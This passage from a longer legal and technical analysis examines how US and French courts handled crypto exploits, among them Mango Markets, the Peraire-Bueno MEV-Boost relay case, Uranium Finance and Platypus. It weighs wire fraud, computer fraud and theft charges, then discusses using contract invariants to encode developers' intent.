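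Traders can dispute a market's outcome even when its rules name a source. In one market, they bet on whether bitcoin will move in 2026 from wallets belonging to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's unidentified creator, and the rules rely on the wallets that the analytics firm Arkham labels as his. By 6 December, traders had challenged two proposals to resolve the market as "Yes" and the question had gone to final review, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*.

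## Whether a trade the code accepts can be fraud

Validators and token holders can decide who keeps the money after an exploit, but they cannot send anyone to prison. American prosecutors tried to imprison people in two cases where the software had accepted everything the defendants did. They charged Avraham Eisenberg, who had already made his deal with Mango's token holders, and the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who took about 25 million dollars from trading bots on Ethereum in 12 seconds. Both cases included a charge of wire fraud, and in both a judge found that the prosecutors had not proved that the defendants lied.

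Under US federal law, wire fraud means using the phone, the internet or similar channels in a scheme to get money or property by deception. The prosecution must prove a material misrepresentation, not just that someone took money unfairly. In *Neder v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court described a material statement as one that has a natural tendency to influence, or is capable of influencing, the person making the decision.

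The misrepresentation can be implied. Someone who orders dinner in a restaurant normally implies that they intend to pay, because everyone knows how restaurants work. A diner who orders while planning to leave without paying has deceived the waiter without saying anything false.

A person can also lie to a program. If a bank uses software to approve loans and an applicant types in a false income, the software acts on the false number and the bank loses money. Most people would call the applicant dishonest even though no human read the form. But the attacker on The DAO entered nothing false. The attacker's contract called the splitDAO function, and the fund's code paid. In such cases, prosecutors have to show that pressing a button or sending a transaction amounted to a statement, and that the statement was untrue.

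### The "borrow" button

Eisenberg drove up the price of Mango's token and borrowed about $110 million against the inflated position. In April 2024, the date TRM Labs gives, a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions on two grounds.

One ground was venue, which led the judge to vacate the two commodities convictions. A federal trial must take place in a district where the crime was committed. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and the judge found that prosecutors had not tied his conduct closely enough to the New York district where they tried him. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that the Justice Department then had to decide whether to prosecute those charges again.

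The other ground applied only to wire fraud. The judge acquitted Eisenberg of that charge because the evidence showed no false statement. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes much of the reasoning. The prosecutors had argued that Eisenberg misled Mango by pressing "borrow" when he had no intention of repaying. The judge answered that Mango had no terms of service and had not required users to promise repayment. "There was just the word 'borrow,'" he wrote, and the button could as well have been labelled "access collateral". The prosecutors also argued that pressing the button gave the impression that the collateral was valuable. But Mango's own software had measured the collateral's value, so Eisenberg "didn't represent anything untrue".

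The point about the button is stronger than it may seem. Borrowing from a bank implies a promise to repay, but borrowers on a DeFi lending platform often give up their collateral instead. A user who presses "borrow" might therefore mean "I will repay this" or "I will repay this or give up my collateral". Eisenberg did give up his collateral, though it was nearly worthless by then.

The judge said Mango had measured the "actual value" of the collateral, which is harder to accept. The software had measured a price that Eisenberg's own purchases had pushed up minutes earlier, and nobody could have sold so large a position at that price. But Eisenberg had made no claim about the value. If a pawnbroker looks up the price of silver instead of asking the customer, the customer has not lied about it, even if the customer cornered the silver market that morning. Cornering the market may be a separate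 crime, but a prosecutor would have to charge it separately.

Two earlier cases, both about traders at Deutsche Bank, help show what counts as fraud. In *United States v. Connolly* (2022), the traders had asked colleagues to slightly adjust the figures the bank submitted for LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate based on the rates at which a panel of banks said they could borrow. Small changes could make the traders' bets more profitable. An appeals court in New York overturned their convictions because a self-serving submission was fraud only if it was also false, and the prosecutors had not proved that the bank couldn't have borrowed at the rates it submitted.

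In *United States v. Chanu* (2022), an appeals court in Chicago upheld traders' convictions for spoofing. The traders had placed large orders for precious-metals futures that they meant to cancel, in order to move the price for their real orders. They made no explicit false statements, but the court held that placing an order on a futures exchange implies a willingness to trade.

Judge Subramanian relied on *Connolly*, reasoning that a bad motive does not make a statement false, even though Eisenberg's motive was plain. He also found nothing at Mango that gave "borrow" a settled meaning like the one an order has on a futures exchange.

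None of this made the price manipulation lawful. The judge treated that charge as a conventional manipulation case and did not acquit Eisenberg of it. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), he judged the purchases of MNGO on other platforms by their effect on the wider market and did not consider Mango's design and lack of rules relevant to them. *MEV law after Avi Eisenberg's (partial) victory*, an analysis of the ruling, adds that the court accepted that the scheme involved a "manipulative device". A trader in another district who repeated the whole operation would be taking a serious risk.

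### The government's appeal

Prosecutors appealed against the acquittal. In a brief of 22 December 2025 they argued that the judge had ignored important evidence and that his ruling "would unsettle traditional understandings of fraud". They made four main points:

- The plain meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay, usually with interest.
- Mango's user guide explained what borrowing involved. Borrowers had to pay interest and keep their "health ratio", a measure of how well collateral covered their debt, above zero.
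- Fraud does not require a contract. Courts regularly uphold convictions for false promises that nobody wrote into one.
- Mango's algorithm was ordinary software, like a bank's loan-approval program, and people controlled it. They paused the platform after Eisenberg's trades.

The guide seems the best of these because it described what the button did, which answers the judge's remark that there was only a word. But the prosecutors needed the passage about the health ratio to state a duty that borrowers accepted, and it may instead have described the point at which the program would start selling their collateral.

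The comparison with bank software correctly shows that an automated lender can be deceived, but it doesn't help much because the judge could accept that and still reach the same ruling. The bank applicant supplies a false income, whereas Mango took its prices from exchanges. People's ability to pause the platform also has little bearing on whether Eisenberg had told them anything untrue.

The government can appeal when a judge acquits someone a jury has convicted, because an appeals court that disagrees with the judge can restore the jury's verdict without a new trial. Eisenberg remained in custody after his acquittal because he was serving four years for possessing child sexual abuse material, which investigators had found when they arrested him over Mango.

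### How a trading bot makes a sandwich

The Peraire-Bueno case concerned the order in which a blockchain carries out transactions. Whoever assembles a block can choose which waiting transactions to include and in what order, and some choices are more profitable than others. The profit available from these choices is called maximal (or maximum) extractable value (MEV).

In a common trade called a sandwich, a bot sees that somebody is about to buy a token, buys the same token just before them, and sells it as soon as their purchase has pushed the price up. The buyer gets fewer tokens for the same money, and the bot keeps the difference.

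Suppose a thinly traded token has a constant-product pool with 100 tokens and 100 dollars, so that each token costs about 1 dollar, and the pool charges no fees. Somebody submits an order to spend 10,000 dollars on the token at any price. A bot sees the order and decides to spend 9,900 dollars first. If another trader can change what comes next, the bot's plan turns into a trap:

| | What the bot expects | What happens in the trap |
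|---|---|---|
| First trade | The bot buys 99 tokens for 9,900 dollars | The same |
| Second trade | The other buyer spends 10,000 dollars on half a token | The other trader sells 99 tokens for 9,900 dollars |
| Third trade | The bot sells its 99 tokens for about 19,900 dollars | The bot can get about 50 dollars for its 99 tokens |
| Result for the bot | A gain of about 10,000 dollars | A loss of about 9,850 dollars |

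The bot's first purchase makes sense only if the other purchase follows it. Bots therefore send their trades in bundles, with the instruction to carry out the whole sequence in the given order or none of it. Ethereum doesn't enforce that instruction, so bots must rely on the people who assemble the block to follow it.

### Seeing inside the block

Most Ethereum validators don't arrange transactions themselves. They use MEV-Boost, free software that the research company Flashbots introduced in 2022. It divides the work between the validator, whose turn it is to propose a block, and specialists called block builders. Coin Center (2025), a cryptocurrency think tank, describes MEV-Boost as a layer on top of Ethereum, outside the protocol that validators must follow. A block normally passes through it like this:

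1. A builder arranges a block, including the bots' bundles, and offers the validator a payment for using it.
2. A relay, which stands between the two, shows the validator only the block's header. This is a short summary that does not reveal the transactions.
3. The validator signs the header and so commits to the block.
4. The relay releases the full contents, and the block goes out to the network.

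A block's contents stay hidden until the validator has signed, because the validator could otherwise copy or rearrange the profitable trades. The loss of deposit for proposing two blocks in one slot is called slashing.

The brothers found a way to get the contents without being held to the block. DL News' *Court dispatch* and Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, together give the following sequence for April 2023:

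1. The brothers set up more than a dozen validators and waited until Ethereum picked one of them to propose a block.
2. They submitted eight bait transactions, which looked like purchases of thinly traded tokens.
3. Bots belonging to three traders prepared sandwiches around the bait, and a builder put them into a block.
4. The brothers' validator signed the header with two important fields set to zero. The relay, called Ultrasound, did not check those fields and released the contents.
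5. A header with those fields at zero could not produce a valid block, so the slot was still open. The brothers put together a different block that kept the bots' purchases but replaced their own purchases with sales.
6. The network accepted the new block. The brothers had the bots' 25 million dollars, and the bots had tokens that hardly anyone wanted.

Prosecutors showed the jury one bot that had paid $2.3 million in USDC for Shiba Inu tokens worth $8.25. A validator's whole deposit was worth well under $100,000 at the time, so losing it to slashing could not have made the scheme unprofitable. Flashbots fixed the bug within 24 hours. Soon afterwards, according to *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026), the brothers reported a different weakness to Flashbots under the name "Low Carb Crusader".

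### The honest validator

Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 and tried them in late 2025. They argued that the bait transactions were one deception and the signed header another, and that the brothers had also misrepresented what kind of validator they were. Ethereum's technical specification describes how an "honest validator" behaves. Prosecutors argued that anyone who runs a validator implies that it will behave that way, so the brothers deceived the other participants when theirs did not.

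Coin Center objected to this theory in its *Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno’s Objections to “Honest Validator” Theory*. It accused the government of trying to "impose a novel and alien code of conduct" on validators and warned that a conviction would discourage people from taking part. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), an industry group, also filed a brief for the brothers after the trial.

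Ethereum's design lends some support to Coin Center's objection. The network requires deposits from validators because some of them may be dishonest. Someone who deals with a counterparty only because it has posted a deposit is relying on the deposit at least as much as on the counterparty's honesty. However, a penalty for doing something doesn't imply permission to do it, just as paying a parking fine doesn't entitle a driver to the space.

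At a hearing early in 2026, the judge, Jessica Clarke, asked whether the slashing penalty worked like a rule. The brothers' lawyer, Patrick Looby, said it was only a "disincentive". The protocol's documents don't clearly settle the question, because slashing is meant both to punish misbehaviour and to make it too expensive to be worthwhile, though it did neither very well in this case.

By then a jury had failed to reach a verdict. The prosecutor, Danielle Kudla, had told the jurors that the law against deceiving people for gain applied on Ethereum as it did on the phone. ForkLog reports that they repeatedly asked for definitions of words like "unlawful" and "misleading", and that one said they could not agree on how to apply the law. In a note to Clarke, quoted in Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules*, the jurors wrote, "Some cried. Many have not slept."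 Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025. According to Law360's *USA v. PERAIRE-BUENO*, the prosecutors wanted to retry the brothers the following year.

At the hearing, Looby compared his client to Eisenberg. He said that both men had used a flaw in software that came without terms of service, and that the bait transactions included no promise that they would end up in a particular order. Kudla answered that nearly every step had been meant to trick the bots. She also said the case differed from Eisenberg's because MEV-Boost had specifications stating that it was designed to stop validators from modifying blocks, and because Flashbots had rushed to repair the bug.

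The specifications and the repair are good evidence of what MEV-Boost's designers intended, better than The DAO's investors had, but they don't show that anyone made a false statement. The bots' owners testified that they would not have let their programs make the trades if they had known what would happen, but most people who lose money on a trade could say the same.

### Clarke's acquittal

On 16 November 2026 Clarke acquitted both brothers, ruling that the prosecutors had not proved any material misrepresentation. The zeros in the two fields of the signed header were false, but she reasoned that they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", because the relay never read them.

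Chowdhary explains this as a rule that a lie nobody relies on cannot be material. That goes a little further than the usual test, under which a statement can be material if it could have influenced the decision. The difference matters with a person, because a clerk who skipped a false line on a form today might have read it tomorrow. But the relay's program would have skipped the zeros in those two fields every time, so the difference matters little here.

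The prosecutors could reply that the relay acted on the signature, even if it ignored the two fields. A validator's signature normally means "I will propose this block", and the brothers didn't plan to propose it. But this argument again depends on whether signing was a promise, and Clarke found nothing that made it one. She described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use".

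She took a similar view of the bait. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, a Reuters report, quotes her observation that the transactions "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". The spoofers in *Chanu* also placed orders to attract other traders without meaning to carry them out, but they did so on a futures exchange, where an order had a settled meaning. The bots' operators had no similar reason to treat a waiting transaction as a commitment, and they were also planning to profit at the expense of whoever had sent it.

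Clarke accepted that the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost's design, but that did not make it fraud. The charge of conspiring to launder money failed too, because it depended on the proceeds of the fraud. (Toon lists a fourth charge, conspiracy to receive stolen property, while Chowdhary lists only three counts in the acquittal.)

Clarke described her ruling much more narrowly than Toon's headline, which presented it as a victory for "code is law". The Jerusalem Post reports that she left open whether the brothers had behaved morally or had broken some law that the prosecutors had not invoked. She considered only whether the evidence, taken in the light most favourable to the government, could support the charges it had chosen. Another charge, such as theft or computer crime, would have raised different questions.

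Clarke's decision is probably final. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977) that the government cannot appeal when a judge acquits a defendant after a hung jury. There is no verdict to restore, and a second trial would put the defendant in jeopardy twice. A higher court is therefore unlikely to review Clarke's reasoning. Other judges may find it persuasive, but they don't have to follow it because she is a trial judge.

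### What would still be fraud

Both judges asked whether the defendant had made a false statement, and Clarke also asked whether the software could have acted on it. Neither held that a program cannot be deceived. Eisenberg failed to repay, but he had not promised to. Mango looked up the price itself. The brothers' header contained false data, but the relay did not use it.

The same approach would probably expose other exploiters to wire fraud charges. The forged prices at Ostium and Hydration resemble the false income on the loan application, because the attacker supplied an untrue number and the program used it. But an attacker who distorts a price by buying in a thin pool supplies no number. The contract computes the price from the amounts the pool actually holds.

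Wire fraud requires deception. Prosecutors may find this frustrating, since a forged price and a manipulated one can each empty a lender, and its developers intended neither. But other laws cover other ways of taking money, and in Eisenberg's case a law against market manipulation was available and fitted the facts better.

American courts had also been narrowing fraud law outside crypto. WilmerHale discusses the Eisenberg ruling alongside the case of Mark Johnson, a bank's former head of currency trading. An appeals court had recently overturned Johnson's 2017 conviction for wire fraud. The two exploit rulings therefore partly reflect a general caution about treating sharp trading as fraud.

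### Platforms without rules

Both judges mentioned the lack of terms of service, so one could object that they rewarded platforms for having no rules. If so, terms written by a careful developer would help prosecutors, and exploiters could defend themselves by pointing out that a careless developer wrote none.

The objection is partly right. *MEV law after Avi Eisenberg's (partial) victory* argues that courts may find it nearly impossible to identify an implied misrepresentation without rules that establish what users expect. Mango's depositors lost the protection of fraud law because someone else had not written any terms for the platform, and most of them had probably never checked whether it had any.

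But when a platform's users are robbed, the missing rules help the thief rather than the platform. A platform that wants prosecutors to be able to act therefore has a reason to write some. In Mango's case, a sentence beside the button might have been enough: "By borrowing, you promise to repay, and you confirm that you have not manipulated the price of your collateral." Eisenberg would then have had to make a false statement to get the money. The developers have less reason to write rules if they lose nothing themselves, or if they fear that written terms would make them look like a regulated business.

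Rules also matter less than the objection assumes. The lack of rules did not decide whether Eisenberg had manipulated the market, and according to the same analysis, some MEV strategies could count as manipulation because of their effects on prices, even if nobody makes a false statement. Terms alone would not have made the zeros in the brothers' header legally material either, because the relay would still have ignored those fields. Prosecutors would have needed a term stating that a validator who signs a header promises to propose that block.

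Nobody can impose such a term on all of Ethereum, but a relay has identifiable operators who could require validators to accept it before connecting. Some validators would refuse and use another relay. Those who accepted would be making a promise to the operators, and a validator who planned from the start to break it would be lying about something the relay uses to decide whether to release a block.

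## Whether exploiting a bug is computer crime or theft

Clarke acquitted the Peraire-Bueno brothers of fraud without deciding whether another law covered what they did. About six weeks earlier, on 7 October 2026, a jury in the same federal district had convicted Jonathan Spalletta, a cybersecurity consultant from Maryland, of emptying a decentralised exchange called Uranium Finance. Like the brothers, Spalletta had sent only transactions that a program accepted. But his prosecutors had charged him with computer fraud instead of wire fraud, so they did not have to prove that he had lied.

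### Permission instead of deception

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which contains two kinds of offence that could apply to an exploit. One is accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. The other is intentionally causing damage "without authorization" by sending a program, code or command. The Act defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs, systems or information. Someone who sends a virus can commit this second offence without making a false statement to anyone.

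Midpage's summary of the New York case *United States v. Yücel* (2015) shows the kind of conduct the damage offence usually covers. Prosecutors accused Alex Yücel of selling software that recorded what people typed, turned on their webcams and let a stranger control their computers. His lawyers argued that even here the words "damage" and "without authorization" were unconstitutionally vague, but the judge rejected the argument.

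The same words are much harder to apply to a smart contract. Yücel's victims owned their computers and had not given him access. A contract takes calls from anyone, and its developers want strangers to use it. Some functions are reserved for administrators and check the caller's address, so a person who bypassed that check would be an intruder in the ordinary sense. But exploiters mostly call functions that are open to the public, as the attacker on The DAO did with splitDAO.

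The Supreme Court narrowed the access offence in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant who was entitled to use a licence-plate database had looked up a plate in return for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, despite his improper reason, because that part of the database was open to him. It compared the question to whether a gate is up (open) or down (closed). A public function is open to everybody, so if a contract's own checks are the only gates, "authorised" means whatever the code permits. The Court left open whether written policies can also serve as gates, but that question does not arise where a platform has none.

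The damage offence avoids part of this difficulty because it depends on whether the person had permission to cause the damage, not on whether they had permission to use the computer. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), an appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT manager who had deleted his employer's backups before he quit. His job included deleting files, but nobody had allowed him to delete those. Similarly, permission to trade on an exchange need not include permission to damage it. Prosecutors still have to show that an exploit damages something.

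### A required product 100 times too low

Uranium's pools followed the constant-product rule, so after each trade the contract checked that the product of the pool's two balances had not fallen. Contracts calculate in whole numbers, so programmers multiply the balances by a large factor to charge a fee of a fraction of a percent. They must use the same factor on both sides of the comparison. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хакер вынес $53 млн из Uranium Finance* that Uranium's check used 1,000 where it needed 10,000.

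Let x and y be the balances before the trade, and x′ and y′ the balances after it. Leaving out the fee, the check required

(10,000 · x′) × (10,000 · y′) ≥ 1,000² · x · y

which simplifies to

x′ · y′ ≥ x · y / 100

A cashier who accepted 100 cents for a bill of 100 dollars would be making a similar mistake.

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens worth 100 dollars each and 100,000 dollars in cash. The product of the two amounts is 100 million, and a correct check would require it to be at least that much after any trade. The faulty check required only 1 million, so a trader could take 900 tokens and 90,000 dollars, leaving 100 tokens and 10,000 dollars. That withdrawal would be worth 180,000 dollars, compared with 99,000 dollars from taking only cash. This fits Antipov's account of the attack on 28 April 2021, in which Spalletta withdrew almost 90 percent of the assets in 26 pools while paying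 in practically nothing. The total was about $53.3 million, and Uranium closed.

A reader could tell what Uranium's programmers had meant from the code alone, because the two sides of the comparison were in different units, a mistake no one would make on purpose. At Mango Markets, the program worked as its developers had designed it, and the weakness was in the design.

Spalletta had already exploited Uranium once. On 8 April he used a flaw in its system for distributing rewards, repeating a series of transactions until he had nearly all the reward tokens, worth about $1.4 million. He later returned most of the money and kept about $386,000, or 28 percent, as a "bug bounty". In *Maryland Man Charged With Defrauding Crypto Exchange Of Over $50 Million*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York calls the bounty a sham that he extorted to help him evade prosecution. The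 Record instead reports that Uranium approached him and offered a bounty if he returned the money. Either way, Uranium was bargaining with someone who already had its tokens, and, like Mango's token holders, it could not promise that the government would not prosecute.

### "I did a crypto heist"

Among other arguments, Spalletta's lawyers said at a hearing in July 2026 that the charges were faulty because he had done nothing malicious with the exchange's code, according to Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*. He had not altered the program, but the law also protects data and the availability of a system, so leaving the code intact is not a complete defence. Judge Jed Rakoff tried the case before a jury that autumn.

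When the trial opened, the defence said the government could not show "whose fingers were on the keyboard", as Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told* reports. Prosecutors answered with Spalletta's own messages. In one he wrote, "I did a crypto heist", and added, "There was a bug in a smart contract, and I exploited it."

By the prosecutors' dates, Spalletta wrote this about two weeks after the first attack and before the second, much larger one, so he was directly admitting only the first theft. The message was still damaging, because it linked him to Uranium and showed that he recognised a bug as a bug. Eisenberg had publicly described his trades as using Mango the way it was designed, whereas Spalletta could hardly claim to have thought that Uranium was giving its tokens away. A defendant's choice of words doesn't settle the legal question, though, because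 a lawful trade is still lawful if the trader later boasts that it was a heist.

In closing arguments, the defence said the exchange had not been "damaged". Law360's *Uranium Heist Didn't 'Damage' Crypto Exchange, Jury Hears* describes computer fraud as the "linchpin" of the case. The money laundering charge depended on the computer fraud charge.

The argument that the attack did not damage a computer has some merit. Uranium's contract ran the same code after the attack as before, and the blockchain's nodes had processed the trades correctly. The pools had lost money, but that is not necessarily damage to a computer. A civil case described in Law Street Media's *N.D. Cal. Judge Refuses to Let Mint Mobile Off the Hook* offers some support. A user sued the phone company Mint Mobile over stolen cryptocurrency, partly under the same act, and Judge William Alsup ruled that the theft was not a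 loss related to a computer or system. The requirements for a private lawsuit differ from the definition of damage in a prosecution, but in both kinds of case the court would have to distinguish harm to a machine from harm to somebody's savings.

However, a smart contract differs from most programs because it depends on the assets it controls to work. An exchange with a tenth of its tokens left can handle only small trades, and Uranium had to shut down. It is reasonable to call that an impairment of the exchange's availability.

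The largest depositors can also leave a pool too small to be useful by withdrawing their own shares, yet nobody would call them criminals. If "damage" includes emptying a pool, the case therefore depends on whether the person had permission to empty it. The indictment apparently judged permission by the purpose of the rules. It alleged that in the first attack Spalletta withdrew far more rewards "than he was authorized to receive", although the contract had paid them all out.

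After a six-day trial (McClallen 2026, *Maryland Man Convicted of $50M Crypto Heist*), the jury took about two hours to convict him on both counts (Law360, *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*). Computer fraud carries up to 10 years in prison and money laundering up to 20.

The jurors deliberated for only two hours, evidently with less trouble than those who had wept over the Peraire-Bueno case. Jurors do not give reasons, so it is unclear from the verdict what in Uranium was damaged or where its users' permission ended. The verdict is also weaker as a precedent than a reasoned judgment. A jury had convicted Eisenberg as well, but the judge overturned that verdict 13 months later. An appeal in Spalletta's case would require judges to define damage and permission for a contract that anyone may use.

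### A guilty plea and an acquittal

American prosecutors brought their first criminal case over an attack on a decentralised exchange's smart contract in July 2023. Crypto Valley Journal's *Lawsuit against DeFi hacker* (2023) says the exchange was probably Crema Finance, on Solana. The prosecutors accused Shakeeb Ahmed, a programmer from New York, of manipulating prices so that the contract credited him with about $9 million in fees he had not earned. He agreed to return all but $1.5 million if the exchange did not report him to the police. He then searched online for the legal consequences, specialised lawyers and ways to leave the country, which suggests he did not think his actions were legal just because the code allowed them.

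The original fraud charge carried up to 20 years, the maximum for wire fraud, but Ahmed pleaded guilty to computer fraud and received a prison sentence. Crypto Valley Journal had expected a conviction to confirm that code is not law. A guilty plea is much weaker support for that view than a conviction at a contested trial, because no judge had to rule on a defence based on the code. The case may also have been easier to prosecute than Eisenberg's if Ahmed himself gave the contract false price data.

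In Paris, a defendant did contest such charges, and won. Platypus Finance issued a dollar token called USP, which users could borrow against collateral. In February 2023 an attacker took about $8.5 million in dollar tokens as follows:

1. The attacker took out a flash loan and deposited the money at Platypus as collateral.
2. Platypus lent the attacker USP against it.
3. The attacker called a faulty withdrawal function, which returned the collateral even though the debt was still outstanding.

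With the collateral back, the attacker could repay the flash loan and keep whatever the borrowed USP would buy. The flaw was as plainly a bug as Uranium's, since a lender has no reason to ask for collateral if borrowers can take it back before repaying their loans.

Investigators quickly identified the attacker with help from the exchange Binance, and the prosecutor asked for him to be sentenced to five years and serve two. On 1 December 2023 the court acquitted both suspects. Fraud requires deception in France, as it does in the United States, and the court found none. Without fraud, there were no proceeds to launder. The Defiant adds that the court did not consider the men guilty of receiving stolen goods, because they had used publicly available contracts as they were written.

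The judge told the attacker that the acquittal was not a "blank check". The attacker still owed Platypus the loan, and Platypus could sue him. The court thus treated the taking as an unpaid debt.

The lawyer Victor Charpiat criticises this reasoning in The Big Whale's *Relaxation of the Platypus hackers* (2026). He thinks the defence exploited the word "contract". A smart contract is a program that may or may not carry out a legal agreement, and the court seems to have assumed that using one creates a loan. Even if there was a loan, he argues, the judge should have asked whether it was valid, since fraud can void a contract. The fraud argument would have met the same difficulty as the prosecution, because the court had found no deception. His first objection is stronger, because even if the attacker borrowed the USP under an agreement, Platypus did not necessarily agree to return the collateral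 before he repaid.

Charpiat wanted the prosecution to appeal, and hoped a higher court would confirm that French criminal law obviously forbids such attacks. But he concedes that courts must interpret criminal law strictly and that its existing categories do not fit DeFi well. Legislators rather than judges should normally fill such gaps. He stresses that the decision came from a court of first instance and need not set a precedent.

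### Whether a machine can consent to theft

A theft charge can succeed without proof of a lie or a damaged computer, but it requires proof that the owner did not consent to the taking. That question is close to whether the taker had authorisation.

In *Kennison v Daire* (1986), the High Court of Australia considered whether a bank had consented to a withdrawal through the way it programmed its cash machine. A man had closed his account but kept his card, and he used it to withdraw money while the machine was offline. When offline, the machine paid up to 200 dollars to anyone with a valid card and code, without checking for an account. He argued that the bank had consented by programming it this way. The court upheld his conviction, reasoning that a bank does not agree to give money to people without accounts just because it makes its machine easy to cheat.

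On that reasoning, the Platypus withdrawal function would not prove that anybody had agreed to release the collateral early, and Uranium's faulty check would not prove agreement either. The comparison is imperfect, because a bank owns its machine and the cash in it and can tell a court what it consented to, while a DeFi pool belongs economically to many depositors, some of them anonymous, who may never have thought about the rule in question. Still, a court would need little evidence to find that depositors did not mean to give a stranger nine-tenths of their tokens.

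### Bug, design or charge

| Case | Main charge | Weakness | What the defendant did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium | Computer fraud | Different scales in one check | Took tokens for almost no payment | Convicted by a jury |
| Crema | Wire fraud at first, then computer fraud | Fees that depended on manipulated prices | Collected fees he had not earned | Guilty plea |
| Platypus | Fraud under French law | Collateral released before repayment | Borrowed, then took the collateral back | Acquitted |
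| Mango Markets | Wire fraud | Loans based on a thin market's price | Drove up the price and borrowed | Acquitted by the judge after a jury convicted |
| MEV-Boost | Wire fraud | Two fields that the relay did not check | Obtained a block's contents and replaced the block | Acquitted by the judge after a hung jury |

The kind of flaw does not explain all of these results. A person who exploits a bug takes what nobody meant to offer, while a person who exploits a bad design uses a rule that the developers chose. That difference would account for Spalletta's conviction and Eisenberg's acquittal, but the Platypus and Peraire-Bueno prosecutions both failed even though Platypus and the relay in the Peraire-Bueno case each had a clear bug.

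The charge explains the American results better. Eisenberg and the brothers won because prosecutors could not prove a false statement, while Spalletta's prosecutors did not have to prove one. It is less clear that another charge would have changed the outcome in Paris. According to Charpiat, the court apparently thought that a loan contract ruled out theft as well as fraud, so the attacker might have won even if prosecutors had not had to prove deception.

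The kind of flaw still affects whether a computer fraud charge can succeed. At Uranium, the arithmetic showed that users had no permission to take 90 percent of a pool. If prosecutors had charged Eisenberg with computer fraud, they would have had to show that his permission to borrow did not extend to gains he had manufactured. Nobody had written that limit down, and a criminal court should hesitate to imprison someone for crossing an unwritten limit.

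There are few cases, and they differ in evidence, country and who decided them. American prosecutors have charged Andean Medjedovic with both wire fraud and damaging a protected computer over exploits of two DeFi platforms, Indexed Finance and KyberSwap. A trial on those charges would allow a comparison of the two laws on the same trades.

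## Ways of building intent into a contract

Nobody had written down the limit that Eisenberg overstepped at Mango Markets, but developers can record at least some such limits before a contract goes live. They can add checks to the code, give somebody the power to step in, or publish terms that tell users and rescuers what they may do.

### Checking the result

An invariant is a condition that must hold at a certain point in a program. If a contract checks the condition as it runs and the check fails, the network undoes the whole transaction. The programmer has to specify only what an attack must not achieve, without foreseeing how it will work. In the pool of 100 ether used earlier to explain The DAO, the raid left 50 ether for members who held 90 tokens. A check comparing the two numbers would have failed and undone the raid.

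In *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026) studied 28 real Ethereum exploits. They wrote a condition for each contract, added it to the code and replayed the attack, which failed every time. Their task was easier than a developer's because they knew what the attacker had done. Even so, they could not write a suitable condition for 25 other attacks within the limit of eight hours per case. Three automatic tools produced only 2 of the 28 conditions.

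The researchers also replayed 108,637 earlier transactions, and 98.3 percent had the same result as before. The rest came from a few contracts, some of which would have become nearly unusable. At the investment service Yearn, the new condition let only the governance account call a certain function, which rejected 88 of 93 earlier calls, all from a routine maintenance bot. The constant-product check at Nimbus, an exchange, was too loose, like Uranium's. The correct check would have rejected 449 past trades by ordinary users, who had presumably never noticed that their trades broke the constant-product rule.

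### A lending pool that passes its own test

For a lending pool, the natural invariant is that its assets always cover what it owes depositors. Suppose depositors have put in 1,000,000 dollars, and the contract lends up to half the reported value of any collateral. As in the earlier example, an attacker pushes a token's price from 100 to 400 dollars, deposits 1,000 tokens and borrows 200,000 dollars. The pool now has 800,000 dollars in cash and a loan of 200,000 dollars on its books. Its recorded assets still total 1,000,000 dollars, so the invariant check passes.

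A more careful programmer would count each loan at no more than its collateral is worth:

assets = cash + the sum, over all loans, of min(loan, collateral × price)

But at a price of 400 the collateral counts as 400,000 dollars, so the loan counts in full and the check passes again. Once the attacker sells and the price returns to 100, the same formula gives 800,000 + 100,000 = 900,000 dollars. The pool is now 100,000 dollars short, but the check missed this because it ran when the attacker took the loan.

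Running the check again later would make things worse, because it can cancel only the transaction in progress. It would reject the next depositor's withdrawal while the attacker kept the money. Hacking Distributed describes a related problem in the 31-line token contract whose checks failed to stop a reentrancy attack. The contract originally required its ether balance to match its records exactly, but anyone could have disabled the contract by sending it a tiny extra payment. The programmer relaxed the rule to "not less than", which allowed the attack.

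Checking at the end of the transaction works better. An attacker with a flash loan usually has to sell the tokens back before the transaction ends, so by then the price is back to normal and the shortfall is visible. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) describes one such system, the Phylax Credible Layer, which the Linea network adopted in January 2026. Developers specify states that should never occur, and the network's operator simulates each transaction and drops any that would produce one. But an attacker who uses their own money, as Eisenberg did, can wait to sell until a later transaction.

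The contract can also refuse prices that differ too much from a reference price that updates more slowly. Bobadilla and colleagues applied a limit of 10 percent above or below the reference to the lending platform Inverse Finance. It stopped the attack, but it would also have rejected at least 33 of 49 earlier price readings, all taken during ordinary market swings.

### A proof that left something out

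A runtime check tests one transaction at a time. Formal verification proves mathematically, before anyone uses the contract, that no input can break a given property. Like Tong's proof about WETH, it shows that the code meets a written specification, but the specification may omit part of what its authors meant.

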